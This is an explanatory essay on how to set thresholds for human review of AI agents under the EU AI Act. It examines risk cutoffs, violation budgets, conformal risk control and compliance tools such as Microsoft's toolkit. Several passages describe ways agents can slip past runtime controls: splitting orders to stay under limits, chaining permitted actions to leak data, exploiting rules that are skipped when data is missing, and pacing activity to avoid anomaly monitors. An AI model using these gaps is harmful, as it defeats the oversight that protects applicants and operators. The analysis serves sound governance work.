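Suppose a recruiter's review costs €5, a wrongful rejection does €2,000 of harm, and recruiters catch 80% of the wrongful rejections they see. The cutoff is then 5 / (2,000 × 0.8), or about 0.3%, so the policy engine holds any rejection with more than a 1 in 320 chance of being wrongful. If the employer prices the harm at €20,000 instead, the cutoff falls to about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200. Pricing the harm ten times higher makes the cutoff ten times lower, and the law states no price. (Some scholars deny that harm to a right can have one.)

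The employer also has to decide whose losses to count. It pays the €5 itself, while most of the €2,000 loss falls on the applicant. If only one wronged applicant in 20 brings a claim, and each claim costs the employer €2,000, the employer loses an average of €100 per wrongful rejection. A cutoff based on that loss would be 6.25%, 20 times the cutoff based on the full €2,000.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a more general form of the rule, which also covers reviewers who stop actions that were fine. Suppose recruiters wrongly overturn 20% of justified rejections, and each mistake costs the employer €50 for an unnecessary interview. Nearly all the rejections held for review are justified, so these mistakes add an average of about €10 to the €5 cost of each review, and the cutoff rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%.

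A cutoff this low works only if the score is a calibrated probability, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues tested their rule on software that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day was as bad as 100 reviews, which put the cutoff at 1% on days when the software predicted safe water. They then trained a second model to estimate the software's chance of error from several signals. It ranked the errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, but the overall result was worse. Reviews and missed warm days together were equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 when using the software's confidence. The second model had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to a reviewer instead of 31%.

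An agent's estimate of its own accuracy may be much further off. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar cutoff for an agent that estimates its chance of being right, and prove that a constant bias in the estimate always raises the expected cost. An agent that is overconfident by one percentage point would in effect apply a cutoff of 1.3% instead of 0.3%. They tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and found that Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 points. The models also differed in how readily they escalated. They estimate that GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, also from OpenAI, did so at about 91%.

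Those models are no longer the newest, and training can correct part of the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a stated accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost of acting. It then made the right choice in almost every case, including on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, and it chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An employer that uses this method still needs a reliable estimate of accuracy from another source.

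### Limited reviewers and errors that spread

The cutoff can affect the share of violations that reviewers catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose reliability falls as the number of escalations grows. If busy recruiters catch only 40% of wrongful rejections, the job-screening agent's cutoff doubles to about 0.6%. The recruiters then receive fewer cases and may catch a larger share of the violations among them, which would justify lowering the cutoff again. The employer has to look for a cutoff at which the assumed catch rate matches the actual one.

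Some employers can review only a fixed number of actions. Yu and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy in that case is to rank actions by the expected saving from a review and hold the highest-ranked ones for review, as long as the saving is positive. The cutoff then depends on the workload, so a recruiter might review a rejection on a quiet Monday, while an identical one on a busy Friday is sent without review.

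The basic rule also treats every action separately, although an agent that writes a wrong entry into a database may rely on it in later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread in this way. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + e × a(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, c is again the cost of a review, e is the expected harm of one unreviewed action, and β is the rate at which errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest choice is to review either everything or nothing. If they do, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions can lie in between, at

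a = (c − e) / (2βe)

If a review costs €5 and β is 1.5, an agent that causes €1.50 of expected harm per unreviewed action should take 78% of its actions without review. At €4 of expected harm the share drops to 8%, and at €5 or more it is zero. An employer would have to estimate β from its own records, since no law or standard gives a value.

### How much automation to allow

A related model sets the amount of oversight for a whole system. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break the expected loss per decision into three factors:

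expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. The proposal is for organisations to measure the middle factor, P(H | F, A), because reviews and stop controls can lower it even if the model does not improve.

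In Srivastava and Sah's example, a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month, 3% of its decisions involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × 50,000, or $1,275 per decision. With more review, only 15% take effect and the expected loss falls to $225. This reduces the lender's expected losses by $1.05 million a month, and the extra review is assumed to cost $100,000.

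The rule for single actions leads to the same choice. The extra review costs $100 per application on average and stops a further 70% of failures, so the cutoff is 100 / (50,000 × 0.7), or about 0.3%. If every application carries a 3% risk, all of them are above the cutoff. But risk usually varies between applications, and a lender with a good risk score for each one could review only the risky ones and save much of the $100,000. Srivastava and Sah's model can't identify those applications because it works with averages.

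The figures in the loan example are invented for illustration, and the model's one real case gives it little support. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, and infer that the software had a 98% chance of failing. This treats the $440 million as an expected loss, but it is what the firm actually lost in one bad outcome. An expected loss is an average over good and bad outcomes, so the probability of failure can't be calculated from a single loss.

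The model also assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be wrong for Knight Capital, where heavy automation may have discouraged testing. They leave validation to later work, which they expect to need more than 500 documented incidents. To use the model for a hiring agent, an employer would also need a severity figure, which again means putting a price on a wrongful rejection.

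### A budget for violations

An organisation can avoid pricing each violation by deciding how many it will tolerate. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, build a framework around such a budget. (Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine.) Each policy j in the framework is a function

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes the agent's identity and registered details (A), its execution path so far (P), the action it proposes (s*), and a record shared by all the organisation's agents (Σ), and returns the probability that the action violates the policy. The shared record makes it possible to catch violations that involve several agents, such as a bank's advisory agent passing deal information to its trading agent. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type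 of action. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to give the same output for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce every probability.

The policy engine then combines the outputs of all the policies into one score for the action:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

If the score is too high, the engine pauses the action or ends the task. The organisation tries to maximise its agents' useful work while keeping the expected sum of their end-of-task scores below a budget, B. Kaptein and colleagues explain that with B = 0.1 an organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

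The combined score grows quickly as an organisation adds policies. If each policy returns 0.05 for the same email, 17 policies give a score of 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 0.58, and 18 give about 0.603. With a cutoff of 0.6, adding the eighteenth policy would therefore block the email. Kaptein and colleagues say that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, but they also list this growth among the open problems. They recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its scores before letting it block anything.

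The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Suppose the 20 policies are different wordings of one privacy rule, so that an email breaks either all of them or none. The probability is then 0.05. If instead no email can break two policies at once, the probability is 20 × 0.05, or 1. The same 20 scores are therefore consistent with any probability from 0.05 to 1. An employer could group overlapping policies and use only the highest score in each group, but it would first have to work out which policies overlap.

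Kaptein and colleagues call calibration "the central open problem". When a policy returns 0.7, 70% of such cases should be violations, but the scores in Kyvvu's engine only indicate how serious a concern is. One of the paper's example policies divides the sensitivity of the data an agent has read by the highest level on the scale. If an agent has read level 3 data on a five-level scale, any message it sends outside the organisation would score 0.6, whether or not 60% of such messages are violations. Adding up scores like this doesn't give an expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.1 can't be read as a limit on that number.

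To calibrate the scores, an organisation needs many past execution paths in which people have marked the violations. According to Kaptein and colleagues, not enough of these records exist yet, and people would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Most of the policies that organisations need avoid this problem because they return only 0 or 1, for example depending on whether a person has approved the step. If all the policies are of this kind, the combined score is also 0 or 1, and a cutoff of 0.3 has the same effect as one of 0.9.

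Even if the scores were calibrated, the budget wouldn't determine a cutoff. With B = 0.1, the average final score must be no higher than 0.002 for 50 job applications in progress, and no higher than 0.0002 for 500. An employer could reach either average by stopping a few very risky tasks or many slightly risky ones, and the framework doesn't specify which. The budget also counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the agent sends a wrongful rejection and then files the CV, the budget may count only the harmless filing, unless the employer has written a policy that still takes the earlier rejection into account.

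Kaptein and colleagues present the budget as a way to carry out the risk management that Article 9 of the AI Act requires. They acknowledge that their framework can't supply the value of B, and Article 9 doesn't either.

### Setting a cutoff from labelled cases

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a statistical method of the same name that works with any score, calibrated or not. However, a score that poorly separates violations from harmless actions will send more cases to review.

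To use it, an employer collects n past rejections, has people label each one as wrongful or justified, and calculates a risk score for each. At any given cutoff, a miss is a wrongful rejection that scores too low to be held. The employer sets a limit α on the expected rate of misses and chooses the highest cutoff for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as if it were a miss. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 1%, misses + 1 can be at most 10, so the employer can allow at most nine misses. It would sort the wrongful rejections from lowest to highest score and place the cutoff just below the tenth score.

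Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected rate of misses on a new case is then no higher than α. The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. A stricter cutoff must also never add misses, and the strictest possible cutoff must stay within the limit.

Researchers who apply the method to agents usually satisfy the last two requirements by counting every action held for review as safe. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a mobile phone. But reviewers also let violations through. Suppose 5% of the job-screening agent's rejections are wrongful, with 1% going out without review and the other 4% going to recruiters. If recruiters catch 80% of the wrongful rejections they receive, another 0.8% get through. Wrongful rejections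 that go out then total 1.8%, even though the method has kept to its 1% limit.

The original proof requires that a stricter cutoff never add misses, so it doesn't apply if a stricter cutoff sends recruiters so many cases that they start approving carelessly and miss more. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rate of misses can then be close to the maximum value of the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases by replacing the original requirement with one about stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case joins or leaves the calibration data.

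Feng and colleagues describe a limit of 1% as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including the held ones. If the policy engine holds 80% of actions, harmful actions that go through could make up 1% of all proposals but 5% of the actions that the agent carries out alone.

The limit also holds only on average across the labelled sets that an employer might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that the software missed. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have been above 10%. An employer collects only one set, so its own result could be above the limit.

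An average over all applicants can hide a high rate in a small group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. In its data, about 12% of fields determined where an action was directed, so a 1% limit across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of those. Similarly, if 5% of applicants are over 60, a 1% limit for all applicants could still allow wrongful, unreviewed rejections for 20% of applicants in that group.

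Rahman and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of field, and an employer could set one for each group of applicants. But the smallest limit the method can guarantee for a group is 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of labelled cases from that group. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 labelled cases, with no misses. Rahman and colleagues had no more than 22 examples of fields containing credentials such as passwords. Depending on the language model, the smallest limit they could guarantee for those fields averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%. They therefore pooled the rarest kinds of field, which gives up the separate guarantee for each.

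### When the agent or its work changes

Exchangeability is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. Suppose 2% of the CVs in the labelled set are photographs taken with a phone, and the agent wrongly rejects a quarter of those applicants while giving the rejections a low risk score. For other CVs, the rate of such misses is 0.4%. The overall miss rate is about 0.9%, which is within the limit. If the employer then advertises on a site whose users mostly apply by phone, and photographs rise to 20% of all CVs, the miss rate rises to 5.3%, even though the agent, the score and the cutoff haven't changed.

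If only the mix of cases has changed, the employer can give the labelled photographs more weight in the calculation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit then holds again, as long as the weights are right. Feng and colleagues use similar weights when the apps on a phone differ from those in the labelled data. Weighting doesn't help if the provider replaces the language model and the new one misreads a different kind of CV. The old labels then describe mistakes the agent no longer makes, so the employer has to label new cases.

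In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) apply the method to whole runs of an agent. They score each step, combine the scores with the formula Kaptein and colleagues use for policies, and calibrate a cutoff for the combined score. The steps within a run don't have to be independent, because the method uses the combined score only to sort runs, not as a probability. The runs must still be exchangeable, an assumption Opoku and Banahene consider "often too strong for real agent systems", where documents, tools and users' questions change.

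They simulated such a change by making the agent's document search and tools less reliable, with a limit of 8% on the share of runs that failed without being stopped. A cutoff calibrated only on final answers let through failures in 10.4% of runs. Cutoffs calibrated on whole runs kept the share below 0.5%, but they interrupted more than 80% of runs. Opoku and Banahene also calculated how far the risk might exceed the limit after the change. The typical margin was 67.5 percentage points, too large for the mathematical guarantee to be useful, even though the whole-run cutoffs stayed within the limit in the simulation.

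The AI Act doesn't set the limit or provide the labels. For an employer with 40,000 rejections, a 1% limit allows an expected 400 wrongful ones to go out without review. Recruiters may also need a lawyer to help label the rejections, because some raise questions of discrimination law.

### Certifying a failure rate before deployment

In the methods described so far, the organisation that runs the agent chooses the limit. Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority choose it. The authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which the system must behave reliably. The developer would then run a statistical test that produces an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system would pass if the bound is no higher than δ.

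They base their threshold on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour. They apply the same figure to an emergency braking system for cars and ask for 99% confidence. They note that a developer can calculate in advance how many tests are needed, but they don't give the number.

The simplest calculation assumes that every test is independent and none fails. If the true failure rate is δ, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 99% confidence this must be no more than 0.01, so

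n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − δ)

For δ = 10⁻⁹ the answer is about 4.6 billion tests. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality instead, a general formula for how far an average can stray from its true value. To keep the error within a margin t at 99% confidence, it requires

n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²)

With a margin of 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests. At a thousand tests a second, the first number of tests would take 53 days to run and the second about 73 million years. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it covers every kind of bounded measurement and doesn't use the fact that results vary little when failures are rare. Levy and Perl themselves call its bounds "notoriously conservative".

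For less demanding limits, the burden is much smaller:

| Maximum failure rate | Tests needed if none fails (exact calculation) | Tests needed by Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin equal to the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | about 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | about 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

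An employer could realistically have people check 459 of the job-screening agent's rejections. If they find one wrongful rejection, the employer would need about 660 checks in total to support the same 1% limit.

Levy and Perl's test is meant to save effort by estimating how often rare failures occur from the shape of a distribution. A program called RoMA makes many small random changes to an input, such as adding noise to a camera image, and records the system's confidence in its leading wrong answer after each change. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error.

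This shortcut isn't precise enough for a limit of one in a billion. In one comparison with exact results for a language model, RoMA's estimates were off by up to 0.17 percentage points. That would matter little for a 1% limit, but it is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. When the test adds typing errors to a language model's input, the values also often fail the check for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. gRoMA also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which again requires an enormous number of inputs. Levy and Perl describe how their method would apply to the braking system but report no measurements from a real one.

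The failure rates here also have different units, since the aviation figure is per hour and the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a failure on any one image counts, and the failures are independent, the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the hourly rate at 10⁻⁹.

For the job-screening agent, this kind of certificate would show that small changes to a CV, such as a different font, rarely change the outcome. It wouldn't show that the outcome is fair, which Levy and Perl explicitly leave outside its scope. A certificate also lapses when the inputs move outside the agreed range, and the provider needs a new one after any significant update. While the system is running, a monitor could detect unfamiliar inputs and switch to a safe fallback, such as passing the application to a recruiter, but it would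 need its own cutoff to do so.

A provider could also combine certification with a runtime threshold by testing the agent and its policy engine together, with the cutoff already in place. It would have to choose the cutoff before the test, because otherwise it could try one cutoff after another until a version passed. If 20 versions each have a failure rate exactly at the limit and are tested separately at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

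Levy and Perl insist that developers must not set δ themselves, because it expresses how much failure a society accepts. They say that no major jurisdiction has set δ for high-risk AI. Article 9(8) of the AI Act leaves test thresholds to the provider, so a provider of recruitment software could set δ at 1%, check 459 rejections and report a pass. If it set δ at 5%, it would need to check only 90.

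## What published compliance tools do

An employer that doesn't want to calculate its own cutoffs can buy or download software that comes with scores, rules and suggested limits. The documentation for these tools shows that few of the numbers come from law.

### One duty from legal article to stored evidence

The most fully documented chain from a legal text to a number concerns training data, not an agent's actions. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, built it on OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. This is a NIST format for writing security requirements and test results as files that software can read. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires it. They added 16 properties for AI and wrote open-source software that carries out the checks. (Cilla Ugarte founded the company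 that maintains the software.)

One of their sample controls takes a single duty through six steps:

1. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.
2. The control turns this into a narrower requirement, that a credit dataset must follow the "four-fifths rule" for gender.
3. The software measures the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate of positive outcomes divided by the other's.
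4. The ratio must be at least 0.8.
5. If it is lower, the software stops the training run. In its two milder modes it would only issue a warning or write to a log.
6. The software stores the measured value, the cutoff and the result in an OSCAL file. A failed check also creates an open repair item, linked to a numbered entry in the company's risk register.

Fidelity loss is the difference between what a legal duty requires and what its coded version checks. Here, most of it happens at the second step. Article 10 contains no ratio, and the four-fifths rule comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, issued in 1978. The control therefore applies a US hiring threshold to European credit.

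Three of the file's 16 properties record the reason for the cutoff, the residual risk that the company accepts, and a reference to any consultation with the people affected. An auditor can therefore see where the 0.8 came from and object to it. The software doesn't use the reason, so a control runs the same way whether its justification is good or poor.

### The two test systems

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the pipeline on two systems that they classify as high-risk. The first was a credit scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. They ran three checks on the data before training and two on the finished model. All passed except the age check, which had a ratio of 0.286 against a cutoff of 0.50. The paper doesn't explain why the cutoff is lower for age than for gender.

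The gender check passed with a ratio of 0.818. However, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Those rates give a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. They don't explain the difference.

These rates also appear to count the wrong outcome as "positive". In this dataset 70% of borrowers are labelled good credit risks, so rates of around 30% must be the shares of bad risks. If the software compared the shares of good risks, the ratio would be 64.84 / 72.32, or about 0.90, and the check would pass. None of the 16 properties defines which outcome counts as favourable. That choice is in the code that calculates the metric, so a compliance officer who reads only the control won't see it.

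After the team reweighted the training data, the model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 1.2 percentage points, and its accuracy was 79.5%. The reweighting didn't address age, and neither of the two later checks covered it. The finished model's results therefore show two passes and no risks, while the failed age check remains in the repair list from the earlier stage.

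The second test used a ready-made model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software checked the model's accuracy separately by patients' age and gender and produced 37 results, but the paper doesn't report the cutoffs or outcomes. The paper also places the system under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers public benefits and services. Medical devices normally enter the high-risk tier through product law, so their duties start in August 2028, not December 2027. A mistake like this doesn't affect the checks, because the software never uses the article number in a calculation.

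All of this happens before a system goes on sale. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe a monitor that could read the same files at runtime, but they haven't built it. If the job-screening agent's ratio for last month's applicants fell to 0.75, such a monitor could warn someone or stop the agent, but a ratio for a whole group doesn't identify which of today's rejections a recruiter should look at.

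### Which duties suit a runtime check

Some duties are therefore better checked elsewhere, and Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to sort them. The first step is to rewrite each requirement as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

In a rule about unreadable CVs, the actor (a) is the job-screening agent, the action (x) is sending a rejection, and the thing affected (r) is the applicant's job application. The condition (φ) is that the agent could read less than 90% of the CV. The decision (δ) is to escalate, the evidence (ε) is a log of the recruiter's answer, and the owner (o) is the head of recruitment. If an employer can't fill in one of the seven parts, it still needs to settle that part.

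The second step is to rate the control on six criteria. A control suits runtime enforcement if:

- the harm must be prevented before the action happens;
- software can observe everything it needs beforehand;
- the rule is crisp;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgment;
- a mistake would be hard to undo;
- the log will clearly show what happened and who was responsible.

Controls that do badly go to another layer, such as system design or a later audit. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

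Koch applies this to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders rates high because the software can look the vendor up in a list. A rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval also rates high. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers be "fair, explainable, and contestable" rates low, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

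The high rating for the €5,000 rule reflects only how easily software can enforce it, so a limit of €500 or €50,000 would get the same rating. Koch calls the figure illustrative and notes that neither NIST nor the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) implies it. Unlike the OSCAL format, the seven parts have no place to record the reason for a cutoff. A precise rule can also miss its purpose, because an agent can stay under the limit by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500 unless the rule also counts earlier orders.

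Koch doesn't specify how to combine the six ratings, and for the job-screening agent they conflict. A discriminatory rejection causes harm as soon as the email goes out and is hard to undo, so two criteria count in favour of a runtime check. At least two count against it, because recognising the discrimination takes legal judgment and information about other applicants. Koch's default would send such decisions to a person, but an employer with 40,000 applicants would still need a way to choose which decisions a person reviews. Koch acknowledges that the method is untested.

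### Microsoft's trust score

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit scores the agent instead of the action. Microsoft announced it in April 2026, in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, as seven free, open-source packages. One is a policy engine that checks every action before it happens, typically in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Another gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000. The online guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes version 3.7.0 as in public preview.

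A high trust score gives an agent more freedom, whereas a high risk score restricts it. The trust score places the agent in one of five tiers, but the tier boundaries differ between Microsoft's documents. The *Trust Score Calibration Guide* starts the standard tier at 500, while the tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* starts it at 400.

| Tier | Range in the guide | Range in the tutorial | Typical permissions in the guide |
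|---|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900–1000 | 900–1000 | Full access, including releasing software and delegating to other agents |
| Trusted | 700–899 | 700–899 | Write access and sensitive data |
| Standard | 500–699 | 400–699 | Reading, non-sensitive writing and ordinary requests to other software |
| Probationary | 300–499 | 200–399 | Reading only, with few tools and a log of every action |
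| Untrusted | 0–299 | 0–199 | No outside access; the agent is blocked or isolated |

The guide limits an agent with a score of 450 to reading, but the tutorial classes the same agent as standard. The tutorial also revokes any agent that falls below 300, so an agent with a score of 250 is both on probation and revoked.

In the guide, the score is a weighted average of four components, each from 0 to 1000:

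trust score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each policy violation takes 50 points off the compliance component, each failed task takes 100 off task success, and each anomaly, such as a burst of activity, takes 200 off behaviour. The identity component depends on factors such as valid credentials. An agent that is idle for a month loses up to 46 points from its total. After a violation, the score recovers by 10 points a day.

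A single violation therefore lowers an agent's total by 17.5 points. Twenty violations bring the compliance component to zero, but if the other three components are perfect, the total is still 650, which is in the standard tier. The agent would lose more only if the violations also counted as failed tasks or anomalies. The formula gives 772.5 for the four components in the guide's worked example, but the guide lists the total as 750.

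Microsoft suggests three sets of score cutoffs for what an agent may do. To send email, an agent needs a score of 700 under the conservative set, 600 under the moderate set and 400 under the permissive set. Microsoft recommends the conservative set for regulated industries and otherwise tells customers to choose based on their risk tolerance. The guide cites no law, standard, incident data or test for any of these figures. The agent with twenty violations and a score of 650 could still send email under the moderate set, although the policy engine might block particular emails under other rules.

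A new agent with a registered identity and a verified sponsor starts at 600, so the choice of set determines whether the job-screening agent can send rejections on its first day. Under the conservative set, it has to wait at least a week because an agent can't move up a tier sooner. An agent can also pass on part of its score to an agent it creates. If the creator's score is 900, the new agent starts at 630 with no record of its own.

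None of these numbers measures whether a rejection was justified. The email cutoff depends on who sends the message, not what it does, so it is the same for a rejection as for an interview reminder. In the tutorial's version of the score, recording a successful task raises the ratings for both output quality and policy compliance. If the employer's software records a success whenever an email goes out without a technical error, sending a wrongful rejection makes the agent look more trustworthy.

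A separate monitor detects unusual activity. In the tutorial, it suspends an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 attempts to use forbidden capabilities. If the job-screening agent makes five tool calls per application, it can process at most 20 applications a minute without being suspended, so 40,000 applications would take about 33 hours. Going faster would trigger the monitor even if every decision were good, and wrongful decisions made slowly enough would not trigger it.

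### Rules in Microsoft's policy engine

Customers can also write their own rules, each with a field, an operator, a value and an action. In one of Microsoft's examples, the engine denies write operations if the "trust_score" field is less than 700. These rules have the same structure as the OSCAL control, but no place to record the reason.

Rule order and missing data affect how strict such rules are in practice. In the tutorial's example, the engine checks rules in order of priority and stops at the first match. The first rule allows verified partners, which are agents with a score of 900 or more, to do anything, so the rules that deny actions never apply to them. The engine also skips a rule if the field it needs is missing. This makes the engine more permissive when the skipped rule denies an action, although Microsoft calls the behavior "a safe default". For example, an employer might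 write a rule to block rejections when less than 90% of the CV was readable. If the agent fails to report the percentage, that rule won't block the rejection.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* also notes that the engine checks each action separately, so it doesn't detect a series of allowed actions that together do harm. If an agent may read a customer database and may also post messages, it can post the customer list in a public channel. The same gap would let the job-screening agent read a medical note in an applicant's file and include it in an email to the hiring manager. Microsoft says it is working on rules for whole sequences.

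The audit log records what the agent tried to do and whether the engine allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint linked to the previous entry, which makes later changes to the log detectable but doesn't show that the engine's decisions were right.

If an error occurs during a check, the engine blocks the action. But if nobody has loaded any rules, it allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks any action that isn't explicitly permitted.

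### Microsoft's regulatory mapping

The toolkit also includes documents that map its features to laws and standards. Their index, Microsoft's *Compliance*, lists 14 mappings, including ones for the AI Act and NIST's framework, and describes them as internal self-assessments.

Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) rates the toolkit as fully addressing 12 of 19 items and partially addressing the other seven. It counts an item as fully addressed if production-ready code for it exists, with tests and documentation, whether or not the code reduces any risk. The assessment calls the 19 items subcategories, but they are NIST's broader categories. NIST divides them into 72 subcategories, which the assessment doesn't rate individually.

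According to the assessment, the toolkit addresses 9 of 11 AI Act articles. The assessment cites Article 28 for the duties of deployers, which are in Article 26. The toolkit also includes a classifier that sorts agents into the Act's four risk tiers, which are separate from the toolkit's five trust tiers. The legal tier depends on a system's purpose and the trust tier on its past behavior, so the job-screening agent would remain high-risk even with a trust score of 950.

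Microsoft lists the lack of bias or fairness evaluation as a high-priority gap. An employer could therefore use a toolkit that addresses nine articles of the Act and still not measure the harm that puts recruitment software in the high-risk tier.

### VeriWeave Govern and the quality of evidence

VeriWeave Govern, a research system from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), makes its final decisions using fixed rules, not its score. It denies an action if any matching rule prohibits it, even if other rules allow it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches. It allows all other actions. Unlike in Microsoft's example, missing information can't make the system more permissive.

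The score rates documents that support an action, such as change approvals or policy documents, on features including their source, signature and date. The engine accepts a document only if it scores at least 0.76 and is of the required type, so weak documents can't replace a missing approval, however many there are.

In tests on synthetic data, the score ranked an acceptable document above an unacceptable one about 98% of the time. But it was badly calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by about 23 percentage points on average, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability.

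VeriWeave's engine made no unsafe approvals in 60,000 synthetic cases, although the answer key followed the same logic as the engine. A more independent test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with relevant experience judged the scenarios separately and agreed on every one, deciding that 80 actions should be allowed, 20 reviewed and 50 denied. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but sent 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed to a reviewer.

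Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, had the same error rate when they ran equivalent rules. The team's provisional labels had also marked 30 of the permitted actions for review, so the extra reviews probably came from the team's cautious interpretation of the law, not from the engine or the 0.76 cutoff. Gemma 4 31B, a language model that judged the same scenarios without fixed rules, made only four errors and allowed nothing forbidden. However, its answers are harder to reproduce for an audit, and the test covered only 150 simplified scenarios.

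VeriWeave also stores the version of the rules behind each decision, so an auditor can rerun an old decision under the rules used at the time, even after the law changes. The scenarios about Annex III systems already use the new start date of 2 December 2027, so the engine doesn't enforce the duties for those systems early.

### Kyvvu's severity scores

The policy engine from Kyvvu, the company behind Kaptein and colleagues' framework, does use its score to make the decision. When an agent starts a task, the engine first checks its registration, including whether its purpose, owner and risk classification are on file and whether anyone has changed its code since registration. It then checks each step and either allows the action, "steers" the agent by pausing it for approval or giving it a hint, or blocks the action and ends the task.

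Unlike Microsoft's engine, it keeps a short record of the execution path, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything, so a rule can block an external email unless an approval came first. The record covers all of an organisation's agents, but it updates with a slight delay, so this engine may miss a violation when many agents work at once.

The engine's scores are hard to compare because they indicate severity, not probability. In one sample policy, the score rises with the number of steps an agent has taken and reaches 1 at a set maximum. If the maximum is 50 steps, an agent on its thirtieth step scores 0.6. Sending an external message after reading level 3 data on a five-level scale also scores 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, the engine would treat a long task and a possible data leak the same way.

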